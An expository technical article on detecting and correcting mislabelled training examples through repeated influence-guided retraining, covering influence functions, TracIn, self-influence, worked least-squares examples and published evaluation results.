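# Finding and relabelling corrupt training examples by repeated influence-guided retraining

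## What is the procedure, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Repeated influence-guided retraining is a procedure for finding and correcting wrong labels in a machine-learning model's training data. A developer trains the model, collects its mistakes on a small set of carefully checked examples, estimates which training examples pushed it towards those mistakes, relabels or removes the most suspect ones, and retrains the model before repeating the cycle. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces the estimating step to early statistical work on how far a single outlier could shift the fitted line in linear regression. In *Debugging Machine Learning Models*, Cadamuro, Gilad-Bachrach and Zhu call a damaging test error a "bug" and define the "fix" as a small set of changes to the training labels that removes the error.

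### Labels, loss and the three sets of examples

In supervised training, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, with a label, the answer the model should learn to give. The model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss function assigns a penalty to each of the model's answers. The simplest one assigns 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one. Most classifiers instead train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label, so confident wrong answers get a large penalty. Training adjusts the parameters until the average loss over the training examples is low.

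The loss compares the model's answer with the given label, whether or not that label is correct. A photograph of a cat labelled "dog" pulls the parameters towards "dog" just as a correct label would. Large networks eventually learn nearly all such errors. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that image classifiers trained well past their best point on data with human labelling mistakes reproduced 99–100% of the wrong labels.

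Corrupt labels hurt some models much more than others. *Gradient-Based Automated Iterative Recovery for Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (2023), which introduced a version of the procedure called G-BAIR, flipped 30% of the labels in a set of 1,000 remarks labelled offensive or acceptable. Average precision (a score up to 1 for how well a model ranks offensive remarks above acceptable ones) fell from 0.92 to 0.31 for a language model with 220 million parameters, but only from 0.98 to 0.87 for one with 62 billion.

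The procedure needs three separate sets of examples. The *training set* is large, and some of its labels are wrong. The *trusted set*, which many papers call the validation set, is small, has checked labels and is not used for training. Tracing starts from the model's mistakes on this set. The *final test set* also has checked labels, but it is not used for tracing, relabelling or deciding when to stop.

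Keeping the test set separate from the trusted set matters because the procedure edits labels until the trusted-set errors go away, so a falling error rate on the trusted set is partly built in. G-BAIR mostly keeps the two separate, but its headline figures are the best test scores over ten rounds, which means the test set was used to choose the round.

Both checked sets take work to build. Developers can't assume that benchmark test sets have clean labels, because Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in ten popular ones are wrong. If a developer can build a large trusted set, it is fair to ask why they shouldn't just train on it. G-BAIR's main experiments used 3,000 trusted examples, three times as many as in the training set, although 300 worked about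 as well. *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (2026) includes a comparison with a model trained on the clean examples alone, and every paper in this area probably should.

### Where wrong labels come from

Crowd workers paid by the piece do much of the labelling, and they disagree. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid six people to judge whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. Agreement on the comments that several people labelled was 0.43–0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An expert who relabelled 120 of the comments blind agreed with the crowd majority 88.3% of the time, and 96.3% when the crowd was unanimous. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from carelessness and some from differing views of what counts as hostile. Because a label can only be wrong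 relative to some standard, a corrupt example has to mean one whose label is wrong by the standard the model is meant to learn.

Automatic labelling is cheaper, but its errors are more regular. Developers collect images by search keyword, write rules that assign labels, or ask a language model. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) describes how "Mouser", a query for cats among the keywords behind the standard image collection CIFAR-10, returned mostly toy guns and pictures from an electronics distributor. Language models cost Hakimi and colleagues about a tenth of a cent per label, against eight cents for a person, and classifiers trained on a large volume of those labels beat classifiers trained on the human ones. But four combinations of model and prompt marked between 21.8% and 32.0% of the same comments as hostile, and several over-flagged talk about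 border control in particular.

Sometimes a label accurately records a bad decision. Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, used a German loan dataset in which, according to earlier research, lenders had systematically turned down applicants under 25. They trained a reference classifier on older applicants only and treated its predictions as the correct labels. By that debatable standard, 96 of 340 training labels were wrong.

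Finally, someone may tamper with the labels on purpose. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives an example in which an attacker picks a region that holds, say, 10% of the inputs and flips just over half of the labels inside it. With the simple family of models in the example, the learner follows the majority label in the region and misclassifies the whole region. Corrupting slightly more than 5% of the labels therefore produces an error rate of at least 10%.

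### Why random and systematic noise differ in difficulty

That attack works because the errors are concentrated. Scattered errors do much less, and for two classes the reason takes a few lines. Suppose chance flips each label independently with probability η, below one half. A model disagrees with a noisy label in two cases: the label is intact and the model is wrong, or the label is flipped and the model is right. Adding the two probabilities gives

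(1 − η) × true error + η × (1 − true error) = η + (1 − 2η) × true error.

Since 1 − 2η is positive, a model with a lower true error also has a lower expected error on the noisy labels. At 20% noise, models with true errors of 5% and 10% have expected errors of 23% and 26% on those labels. The ranking stays the same but the gap shrinks, so random noise increases the amount of data needed. In the bound that Diochnos proves, the number of examples needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², which is about 2.8 times as many at 20% noise as with clean labels, and 25 times as many at 40%.

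*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to more classes. With ten classes and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong answers, the right label remains the most common one until 90% of labels are wrong. If every error for a class lands on the same wrong answer (for example, cats are always labelled as dogs), the threshold drops to 50%. If errors depend on the input, there may be no safe error rate, because a low overall rate can hide regions where most labels are wrong. In the paper's experiments on artificial two-dimensional data, the most damaging pattern significantly lowered a small network's accuracy with only 10–20% of labels wrong.

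The evidence on real data is more mixed. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) notes that models do substantially worse under human mistakes than under artificial random flips. But in the keyword-collected images above, structured noise was less harmful than random noise at about the same error rate. Errors such as labelling a toy gun "cat" may be mild, since hardly any real cat looks like a toy gun. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) found networks robust even to structured noise, provided the right label stayed the most likely one by a small margin. This fits Oyen and colleagues' account fairly well.

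How much damage an error does is a separate question from how easily it can be detected, though, and detectability matters more for a repair procedure. A scattered error contradicts its neighbours, but Zhang and colleagues argue that a systematic error is much harder to detect "because the data appear self-consistent". If lenders turned down nearly every young applicant, comparing young applicants with each other will not reveal a problem. The contradicting evidence has to come from outside the training set, and the trusted set is meant to supply it.

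### The loop

The inputs are a training set *D*, a trusted set *V*, a final test set *T*, and a limit *b* on how many examples to change per round.

1. **Train** a model on *D*.
2. **Collect errors:** run the model on *V* and keep the examples it gets wrong.
3. **Score** every example in *D* with an influence score, an estimate of how the loss on those errors would change if the training example had more weight.
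4. **Select** up to *b* examples whose scores mark them as harmful.
5. **Act** on each selected example: give it a replacement label, remove it, or send it to a person.
6. **Retrain** on the altered *D*.
7. **Test for stopping.** If the budget is spent, the round limit reached or performance on *V* good enough, stop and measure the model on *T*. Otherwise go back to step 2 with the new model.

Every step leaves something to decide. G-BAIR and the human-assisted pipeline in *Chef* (Wu, Weimer and Davidson, 2020) both run the whole loop, but they use quite different options at these steps.

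| Step | G-BAIR | Chef |
|---|---|---|
| Train | A small block of trainable numbers that steers a fixed language model | Logistic regression on features from a pretrained network |
| Collect errors | Misclassified examples among 500 drawn from the trusted pool each round | Loss over the whole trusted set, right answers included |
| Score | Similarity between the parameter changes that two examples call for | Estimated effect of each possible new label on trusted-set loss |
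| Select | The three most influential examples per error, then the 20 that recur most often | The most harmful examples in small batches, 100 in total |
| Act | Swap the label (there are only two) | Human majority vote, with the computed suggestion as an optional extra voter or sole labeller |
| Retrain | Train again on the altered set | Train again, or update the old model incrementally |
| Stop | After ten rounds | When the budget runs out or the model is good enough |

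Some of these choices constrain others. Swapping labels automatically is easy with two classes, but with ten classes a flagged label has nine possible replacements. The computation required also limits the choice of scoring method. Zhang and colleagues search for the smallest set of label changes that would make the trained model agree with the trusted set, rather than scoring examples one at a time. Wu and colleagues ran this search only once in their comparison because it took so much computation.

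In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues took 400 clear images of digits and gave each the label that a neural network produced from a heavily blurred copy, to imitate an annotator with poor eyesight. This made 133 of the labels wrong; a picture of a 5, for example, was labelled 3.

Training on the 400 images makes the classifier slightly more likely to read fives of that shape as threes. Suppose that one of the 160 trusted images, also a five, is misread as a 3. The scoring step estimates how giving each training image more weight would change the loss on that trusted five. The mislabelled five looks like the trusted one but has the wrong label, so it scores as harmful and the selection step adds it to the list. Changing its label to 5 gives the largest estimated drop in loss on the trusted images, so 5 becomes the new label. Retraining then uses the image as an example of a 5, and the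 classifier may now read the trusted five correctly too.

Zhang and colleagues proposed label fixes but did not retrain on them. A standard influence method flagged this image and proposed the label 5. It also flagged an image of a 3 labelled 1 and proposed 5, so in a real loop that image would have entered the next round with a new wrong label. An example can also be harmful without being mislabelled.

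### Three relatives

Dropping high-loss examples needs no trusted set, because it treats a training example as suspect when the model fits it badly. But a fully trained network may fit every example, including the mislabelled ones. In one of Li and colleagues' comparisons, the finished models' predictions differed from at most 1.9% of the training labels, although between 8% and 58% of those labels were wrong.

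Active learning also retrains the model repeatedly, but it starts from *unlabelled* examples and picks the ones that would be most informative to label. It does not change existing labels.

Noise-tolerant training also keeps the original labels, but changes how the model learns from them. For instance, *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) proposes loss functions that reduce the effect of likely mislabelled examples on training.

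### One round or many

Many of the papers cited for this procedure run only one round of it, and some run only part of a round. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, flipped 10% of the labels in a spam dataset, ranked the emails by self-influence (each example's estimated effect on the model's loss on that same example) and simulated a person checking down the list. They did not use a trusted set to start the tracing or trace again after the corrections. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), the source of G-BAIR's scoring method, used much the same test. *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (2018) started from errors on a small trusted set, then worked through a single list of suspects. Cadamuro and colleagues call model development iterative but study one step of the cycle. A survey,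 *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024), describes the usual pipeline as detecting suspects once and then handling them once, with repeated passes as an optional refinement.

A one-round experiment tests whether the scores can find errors that were already in the training set. From the second round on, the training set also contains labels assigned by the procedure, and the new scores come from a model trained on those labels. A scoring method could do well in the first round and badly in later ones, so evidence that tracing works, or that relabelling helps once, is not evidence that repeating them helps.

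## How is a mistake traced back to training examples?

The most direct way to find out what one training example did to a model is to delete the example, retrain and compare the two models. If the loss on a trusted example drops, the deleted example was harmful to it. Statisticians call this leave-one-out retraining, and for *n* examples it takes *n* + 1 training runs. Neural networks need even more runs because their training involves random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Two runs on identical data therefore give somewhat different models, and this difference can hide the effect of one example. Hammoudeh and Lowd estimate that measuring every example's effect to within a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of *n*/σ² runs. *Under the Influence* (2026) calls even one retraining per example infeasible for large language models. A procedure that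 traces errors again in every round would also have to repeat all these runs each time.

Influence functions estimate the same effect from a single trained model.

### Deriving the influence function

Here *z* denotes a training example, *v* a trusted example, θ the model's parameters and L(z, θ) the loss on *z*. The goal of training is to find the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average training loss, R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). The derivation uses the gradient ∇L and the Hessian H. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of R, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction.

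*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* sets out the standard argument:

1. Instead of deleting *z*, give it a little extra weight ε. Training now minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ), and its solution moves from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ. Deletion is the case ε = −1/n, because every example starts with weight 1/n.
2. At the new minimum the slope is zero, so ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.
3. Replace each term by its first-order Taylor expansion around θ̂, a straight-line approximation. The first term becomes ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ, and ∇R(θ̂) is zero because θ̂ was a minimum. The second becomes ε ∇L(z, θ̂) if we drop the product of the two small quantities ε and Δ. This leaves HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0.
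4. Solve for the shift in the parameters: Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).
5. By the chain rule, the loss on *v* changes by about ∇L(v, θ̂)ᵀΔ. Dividing by ε gives the influence score:

I(z, v) = −∇L(v, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A positive score means that extra weight on *z* would raise the loss on *v*, so *z* is harmful. Deleting *z* would change that loss by an estimated −I(z, v)/n. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) use the same convention in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, but Hammoudeh and Lowd give positive scores to helpful examples. A developer who takes scores from one tool and a selection rule from another can mistakenly delete the most useful examples.

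The same argument gives the effect of changing a label. If z′ is the example *z* with its label changed, moving weight 1/n from *z* to z′ changes the loss on *v* by about (I(z′, v) − I(z, v))/n. Chef uses scores of this kind for each possible new label.

The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, can change whether a training example counts as helpful or harmful. Without it, a score only measures whether two examples pull the parameters the same way. Including H⁻¹ gives more weight to pulls in directions where the rest of the training data resists little. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* shows the effect on a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Because pixel values are never negative, leaving out H⁻¹ makes every training 7 count as helpful to a test 7 and every training 1 as harmful. The full formula shows that many of the training 7s are harmful too, even though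 they are correctly labelled, because they look so unlike the test image that they make the model less likely to classify it as a 7.

Harmful examples with correct labels are unavoidable. At an exact minimum the training gradients sum to zero, so the influence scores for any trusted example also sum to zero. Unless every score is zero, some must be positive, even in a dataset with no wrong labels. In a realistic case from the same paper, a hospital dataset contained 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, and the model trained on the remaining data misclassified many children in the test set. For one such child, the scores of the four remaining training children were 30–40 times as large as the next largest. The three readmitted children were harmful and the fourth was helpful. All four labels were correct,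 and the missing records caused the errors.

### A four-point example

Suppose we fit the line y = bx to the points (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, −4). The last label is corrupt and should be 4. The trusted set is one separately checked measurement, (2, 2).

The least-squares slope is b = Σxy/Σx² = −2/30, or about −0.067, so the model predicts −0.13 for the trusted item instead of 2. With the loss ½(y − bx)², the gradient for each point is −x(y − bx) and the Hessian is the average of x², which is 30/4 = 7.5. The trusted item's gradient is −4.27.

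| Training point | Error, y − bx | Gradient | Influence score on trusted (2, 2) | Size of self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.07 | −1.07 | −0.61 | 0.15 |
| (2, 2) | 2.13 | −4.27 | −2.43 | 2.43 |
| (3, 3) | 3.20 | −9.60 | −5.46 | 12.29 |
| (4, −4) | −3.73 | 14.93 | +8.50 | 29.73 |

The influence scores correctly identify the corrupt point as the only harmful one, but they are less accurate at predicting the effect of deleting it. The first-order estimate is that deletion moves the slope by 14.93/30 = 0.50, to 0.43, while the true slope after deletion is 1. The estimate falls short because it divides by the curvature of all four points, Σx² = 30, which includes 16 from the deleted point. Dividing by the remaining 14 gives a slope of exactly 1.

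Relabelling the point to 4 does not change the Hessian, which here depends only on *x*. The least-squares solution is linear in the labels, so the estimated slope is exact. The label rises by 8, so the slope rises by 8 × 4/30 = 1.07, and the new slope is 1.

Even an exact slope can give an inaccurate estimate of the loss. Either repair makes the trusted prediction perfect and lowers its loss by 2.28. The influence formula predicts a drop of 2.12 for deletion, which is close only because two errors nearly cancel, and 4.55 for relabelling, about twice the actual drop. A straight-line estimate doesn't account for the loss flattening out as it approaches zero. Comparing the two predictions would therefore suggest that relabelling is far better, when here the two repairs are equally good.

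### Assumptions and cost

The derivation assumes that θ̂ is an exact minimum, that the loss has second derivatives, and that the average loss curves upwards in every direction (H is "positive definite"), so that H has an inverse. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets all three conditions. Deep networks usually don't, because developers stop training before the minimum and the loss may curve downwards in some directions. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant λ to the diagonal of H. How accurate the scores then remain has to be tested by experiment. Hammoudeh and Lowd also explain that for deep networks the estimate is closer to the effect of fine-tuning the existing model than to that of retraining from scratch, which is what the loop does.

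The size of H is another problem. A model with *p* parameters has a Hessian with *p*² entries, so a network with one million parameters, small by current standards, would need about four terabytes to store it. Inverting it takes on the order of *p*³ operations.

Fortunately the score never needs H⁻¹ by itself. It needs the vector s = H⁻¹∇L(v), known as an inverse-Hessian-vector product, and once that is available the score of each training example is just −s·∇L(z). Software can multiply the Hessian of one example's loss by a vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, without ever writing the matrix down, and two methods build *s* out of such multiplications. Conjugate gradients treats the task as a minimisation, because *s* is the vector *t* that minimises ½tᵀHt − ∇L(v)ᵀt. LiSSA, a random-sampling method, starts from s₀ = ∇L(v) and repeats

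sⱼ = ∇L(v) + (I − Hⱼ) sⱼ₋₁,

where I is the identity matrix and Hⱼ is the Hessian on a freshly drawn example or small batch. This is the matrix version of the series 1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …, and it converges only after the developer scales the loss so that the curvature is small enough. Zhu and Cangelosi note that LiSSA often needs thousands of multiplications, and that the random batches add error. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite cases in which computing *s* for a single test example took several hours.

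A model may make hundreds of errors on the trusted set, each with its own *s*. Because the score is linear in the trusted example's gradient, a developer can add up the gradients of all the errors and then solve for *s* once, which gives each training example's total influence on those errors. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) similarly ranks training examples by their average influence on all the misclassified test items. With a combined score, an example that causes one error and prevents another scores near zero because the two effects cancel. G-BAIR avoids this by ranking the examples separately for each error, but it then needs a score for every pair of training example and error.

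Even when *s* takes little compute, the developer still needs a gradient for every training example. *LoRIF* (2026) identifies storing or recomputing those gradients as a separate bottleneck when a developer makes repeated queries over a large dataset. Stored gradients also go out of date each time the loop retrains the model, because they depend on its parameters.

### The Fisher matrix as a substitute

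*Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) reports that label noise itself makes the Hessian less usable. The paper's system, CINCER, flags incoming examples whose labels look implausible given the model's predictions. It shows a person each flagged example with a "counter-example", the training example that most strongly makes the label look wrong, and the person can relabel either. CINCER needs influence scores because the incoming label may be right and the counter-example's label wrong. But the scores it got from the Hessian were unstable, because the networks had rarely reached a minimum and the wrong labels badly distorted the curvature. Further training, extra regularisation and other standard remedies did not give satisfactory results.

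They replaced H with the Fisher information matrix. For each training input, take the gradient of the log-probability of a possible label, multiply that vector by its own transpose, and average over the labels in proportion to the model's own predicted probabilities; then average over all the inputs:

F = (1/n) Σᵢ E_y [∇log P(y | xᵢ, θ) ∇log P(y | xᵢ, θ)ᵀ]

Every term is the outer product of a vector with itself, so F never has negative curvature, whether or not training has finished. The given labels don't appear in the formula and affect F only through the parameters learned from them. When the model approximates the distribution of the data, F approximates H. With noisy labels it probably won't, though Teso and colleagues argue that F still captures much of the curvature.

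F is as large as H, so it also needs simplifying. In their experiments, the best results came from "Top Fisher", which uses only the parameters of the network's last layer. For an ordinary softmax classifier whose lower layers stay fixed, the Fisher matrix and the Hessian of the last layer are identical, so much of the gain presumably comes from ignoring the lower layers. But using only the last layer can miss some corrupt examples, since Hammoudeh and Lowd report that some deliberate attacks on training data show up clearly in the last layer and others only in the first.

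Researchers who want to keep all the layers often use the Gauss–Newton matrix, a close relative of F, and approximate it with K-FAC or its refinement, EK-FAC. These methods treat each layer separately and express its block of the matrix as a product of two much smaller matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then requires inverting two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices instead of one that is a million by a million.

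The crudest simplification replaces the matrix with the identity, which leaves the product of two gradients. A different line of reasoning leads to nearly the same quantity.

### TracIn: following the training run

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* introduced TracIn, which looks at what happened when training used an example rather than what would happen without it. If training processes one example at a time, the loss on the trusted example *v* rises or falls a little at each step, and TracIn attributes that change to the example used in that step. Over the whole run, these contributions sum to the total change in the loss on *v*.

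A step of size η on example *z* changes the parameters by −η∇L(z). To first order, the loss on *v* then falls by η∇L(v)·∇L(z). Replaying every step would be impractical, so the working version uses *k* checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved during training:

TracIn(z, v) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ)·∇L(v, θᵢ), for i = 1 to k.

Positive scores mark "proponents", which lower the loss on *v*, and negative scores mark "opponents". The sign has to be reversed to match the convention above.

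TracIn does not need a Hessian or a model at a minimum of the loss, so it can be used on a half-trained model. When a dataset contains the same example twice, leave-one-out scoring can give both copies low scores, because deleting one may change almost nothing even though together they matter a great deal. TracIn instead credits each copy with its own effect on the parameters.

The scores depend on which checkpoints are used. In one experiment on small colour photographs, scores from the 30th checkpoint turned up more mislabelled deer and frogs, and those from the 150th more mislabelled trucks, probably because the network learned the classes at different times. The paper recommends checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily. Near the end of training the gradients are tiny, and scores from the final model alone can be noisy. Even so, researchers often choose checkpoints for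 convenience. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), which traces a language model's harmful replies to its training examples, uses only the last checkpoint. It also replaces the product of the gradients with their cosine similarity, which compares only their directions.

Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that gradient lengths can vary by several orders of magnitude, so examples the model gets wrong tend to appear influential on every prediction. Dividing each gradient by its length reduces this problem, which helps when the aim is to explain one prediction. The benefit is less clear when the aim is to find wrong labels, because a mislabelled example that the model has not yet learned has a long gradient due to the disagreement between its label and the model's prediction. Dividing by the length removes that evidence, but keeping it also gives higher scores to examples that are merely difficult.

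The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, while most large models are trained with optimisers such as Adam that rescale each step. The four-point example can't help choose between these methods because it has only one parameter. Its Hessian is therefore a single number, and TracIn at the final checkpoint gives the same ranking as the influence function.

### Self-influence, which needs no trusted set

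An example's self-influence is its score when *v* equals *z*. Giving an example more weight lowers the model's loss on that example, so the score is never positive under the sign convention used here, and papers rank examples by its absolute value.

A large self-influence means that the model fits the example mainly because the example was in the training set, which is one definition of memorisation. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) explains that a model would not reproduce a wrong label unless it had trained on it, whereas it can usually infer a correct label from similar examples. In the four-point table, the corrupt point has by far the largest self-influence.

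This makes self-influence attractive when checked labels are scarce, but it has two weaknesses that scores on trusted errors don't. First, it doesn't show whether an example is harmful, and rare but correctly labelled examples also have high self-influence. Second, it depends on the example being unusual. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) found that near-duplicates greatly reduce self-influence even when the model has memorised the content almost word for word, so repeated errors can be missed.

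Systematic noise can cause self-influence to rank a correct point above corrupt ones. Entering the corrupt point (4, −4) twice, for a total of five training points, lowers the slope to −0.39. The correct point (3, 3) now has the largest self-influence, at 17.0, while each corrupt copy has 10.3, so a person checking points in that order would start with a good label. The scores on the trusted item still separate the two kinds of point, with each corrupt copy at +5.89 and every correct point negative. The trusted set helps only if it has examples in the affected region, since otherwise there is no error to trace.

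### Starting from the repair

Cadamuro and colleagues approached the problem from the other end in 2016, by searching directly for the smallest fix to a given error. If Δ is now the list of changes to the labels, the best fix minimises

(loss on the errors after retraining with the changed labels) + λ × (size of Δ),

where λ sets the price of each change. They wanted the fix to be small so that a developer could inspect it, and so that the retrained model would keep its accuracy elsewhere. The search that Zhang and colleagues later ran on the blurred digits has a similar form.

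For most models, evaluating a single candidate fix means retraining. Least squares is an exception, because its parameters are a fixed matrix times the labels. Changing label *j* by Δⱼ moves the prediction for a trusted input x* by exactly aⱼΔⱼ, where

aⱼ = x*ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xⱼ

and X is the table of training inputs. With one error to repair, and size measured as the sum of the absolute changes, the cheapest fix puts the entire change on the example with the largest |aⱼ|, since that label moves the prediction furthest per unit. The formula for aⱼ contains no training labels. The ranking of suspects therefore depends only on the inputs, and would be the same whichever label was wrong.

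In the four-point example, the values of aⱼ are 0.07, 0.13, 0.20 and 0.27, so the fourth point ranks first. The trusted prediction is 2.13 too low, and 2.13/0.267 = 8, so with λ close to zero the method raises the fourth label from −4 to 4. This is correct only because the wrong label is on the point with the largest *x*. If the labels were −1, 2, 3 and 4, with the error on the first point, the method would still choose the fourth point and change its label from 4 to 4.5. The trusted prediction would then be correct, but the first and fourth labels would both be wrong. For this second set of labels, the influence function gives the first point a score of +0.07 and the other three negative scores.

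A little algebra shows where the methods part. In least squares,

I(zⱼ, v) = −n × (error on *v*) × aⱼ × (error on zⱼ).

The influence score contains the same aⱼ, multiplied by how badly the model fits the training example. The training label affects the score through this last factor.

When several errors are repaired at once, the training labels do affect the fix, but only through the model's mistakes on the trusted items. For models without a formula of this kind, Cadamuro and colleagues used the similarity between training and test examples instead. They tried this on ensembles of decision trees that predicted flight delays from 500,000 past flights. Choosing which labels to change by comparing flights' paths through the trees often repaired errors several times better than comparing their raw data, and retraining did not significantly affect results on the rest of the test set. The experiment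 measured whether a fix repaired the error, so a fix would have counted as a success even if every label it changed had originally been correct.

### Why the scores of a group don't add up

The loop changes a batch of examples in each round. Summing their influence scores to estimate the batch's effect can be inaccurate, because the effects of individual changes don't simply add up when the model is retrained. In the five-point dataset with two corrupt copies, deleting one copy raises the slope by only 0.32, because the other still holds the line down. Deleting both raises it by 1.39, more than four times as much, while the two influence estimates sum to only 0.42.

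Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, compared the summed influence scores of groups of training examples with the actual effect of removing those groups. They trained logistic regression on five real datasets, built 1,700 groups from each, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training set, and retrained without each group. They chose most of the groups to be as difficult as possible for the estimates, with members that shared a feature, clustered together or all strongly affected the same test example. The summed scores often greatly underestimated the effect of removing a group, but they ranked the groups almost correctly, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99.

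As in the four-point example, the estimate falls short mainly because the formula uses the curvature of the full dataset, including the part that the deleted examples contributed. A Newton step, which recomputes the Hessian without the group, was far more accurate in most of their tests and is exact for squared loss. But it needs a new matrix inverse for every group, so nobody uses it to search through groups. For *k* copies of one example in least squares, the correction is to divide the summed estimate by 1 − k·x²/Σx². Here the divisor is 1 − 32/46, which changes the estimate from 0.42 to 1.39.

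The good ranking has been observed, but theory doesn't guarantee it. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data on which the influence estimate and the Newton step had opposite signs for some groups. They left open whether the pattern holds for neural networks. They also found that the scores reliably underestimated the effect on a test example's loss only when deleting the group increased that loss. This matters for label repair because deleting corrupt examples should reduce the loss. In that case, the flattening of the loss counteracts the underestimation, and the estimate can be too large or too small.

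Some newer methods try to correct the sum without much more computation. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) shows that the underestimate is especially common when a model has about as many parameters as training examples or more, even in logistic regression, and offers an adjusted score that takes only slightly longer to compute. It also describes poisoned datasets that ordinary influence functions would miss and the adjusted score would catch. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) considers adding examples instead of deleting them, where the sum is too high. Two near-duplicates each look valuable, but adding both helps little more than adding one, so the sum counts the same benefit twice.

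A ranking may be good enough to choose a batch even when the predicted improvement is far off, but a rule that stops the loop once the predictions become small could stop too early. The scores also need recomputing after each change. With two corrupt copies, deleting either one is estimated to lower the trusted loss by 1.18. Deleting one and retraining raises the estimate for the other to 2.12.

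## How well do influence scores find wrong labels?

Researchers usually test a scoring method by planting errors and counting how many it finds. They take a dataset whose labels they treat as correct, change a known share of them, train a model on the result and rank the training examples from most to least suspect. A simulated inspector then works down the list and corrects each planted error it reaches. The resulting curve shows the share of errors found after checking 5%, 10% or 20% of the examples.

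The best possible curve of errors found against examples checked depends on the share of labels that are wrong. If that share is *f*, checking a share *k* of the examples at random finds a share *k* of the errors on average. Checking the same number in the order of a perfect ranking finds *k*/*f* of the errors, until none are left. A perfect ranking therefore finds at most 1/*f* times as many errors as random checking. This limit is ten times at 10% noise but only two and a half times at 40%, so methods tend to look more alike on very noisy data.

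### Tests from 2017 to 2022

Koh and Liang's *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* tested this on a spam dataset of 4,147 emails, using logistic regression. The test was repeated 40 times, with a different 10% of the labels flipped each time. Checking emails in order of self-influence repaired the dataset with fewer checks than going through them at random or starting with those that had the highest training loss.

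*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* planted more realistic errors. The authors first trained a network on the correct labels of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They then gave 10% of the images the wrong label that network scored highest, and trained again. The new network reproduced 99.6% of all the training labels, so it must have learned at least 96% of the wrong ones, and its test accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 93.4% with correct labels. Checking the first 20% of TracIn's self-influence ranking, or 10,000 images, would have found more than 80% of the 5,000 errors. Checking the same number of images would have found less than 50% with influence functions or representer points (a method that writes each prediction as a weighted sum over training examples), and about 20% by chance.

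All three methods used only the network's last layer. TracIn also used checkpoints from earlier in training, before the network had fitted all the errors, which probably explains part of its lead. The comparison didn't include training loss, so it is unclear whether simply recording each image's loss at the same checkpoints would have worked as well.

*Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) compares influence scores with plain training loss. Gradient-boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees and are often the best models for tabular data. In experiments on 22 tabular datasets with four software implementations, Brophy and his co-authors altered 40% of the training labels, added up each training example's influence on a small set of examples with unaltered labels, and inspected up to 30%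 of the training data. The two best methods, BoostIn (which adapts TracIn to trees) and LeafInfSP (a fast relative of influence functions), ranked slightly ahead of training loss on average, but all three found a similar number of errors.

With 40% of labels wrong, no method had much room to outperform the others. The result is still disappointing for influence scores, because they used a checked set of examples, which the repeated procedure relies on, and the loss baseline did about as well without one.

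### Results from 2025 and 2026

Zhu and Cangelosi looked for errors that were already in the data, rather than planted ones, by computing self-influence on the original MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. They inspected the 20 highest-ranked images themselves and judged 16 to be wrongly labelled or ambiguous. Two images labelled 3 looked more like malformed 8s, for instance, and one labelled 2 was barely legible.

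A random sample of MNIST would contain far fewer ambiguous or mislabelled images, so the ranking clearly favours them. But the count combines the two kinds, and an ambiguous digit may have no better label. The top 20 images also don't show how many errors are further down the list. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that self-influence has a better theoretical basis than loss for finding wrong labels, but they don't report how many of the 20 highest-loss images were ambiguous or mislabelled.

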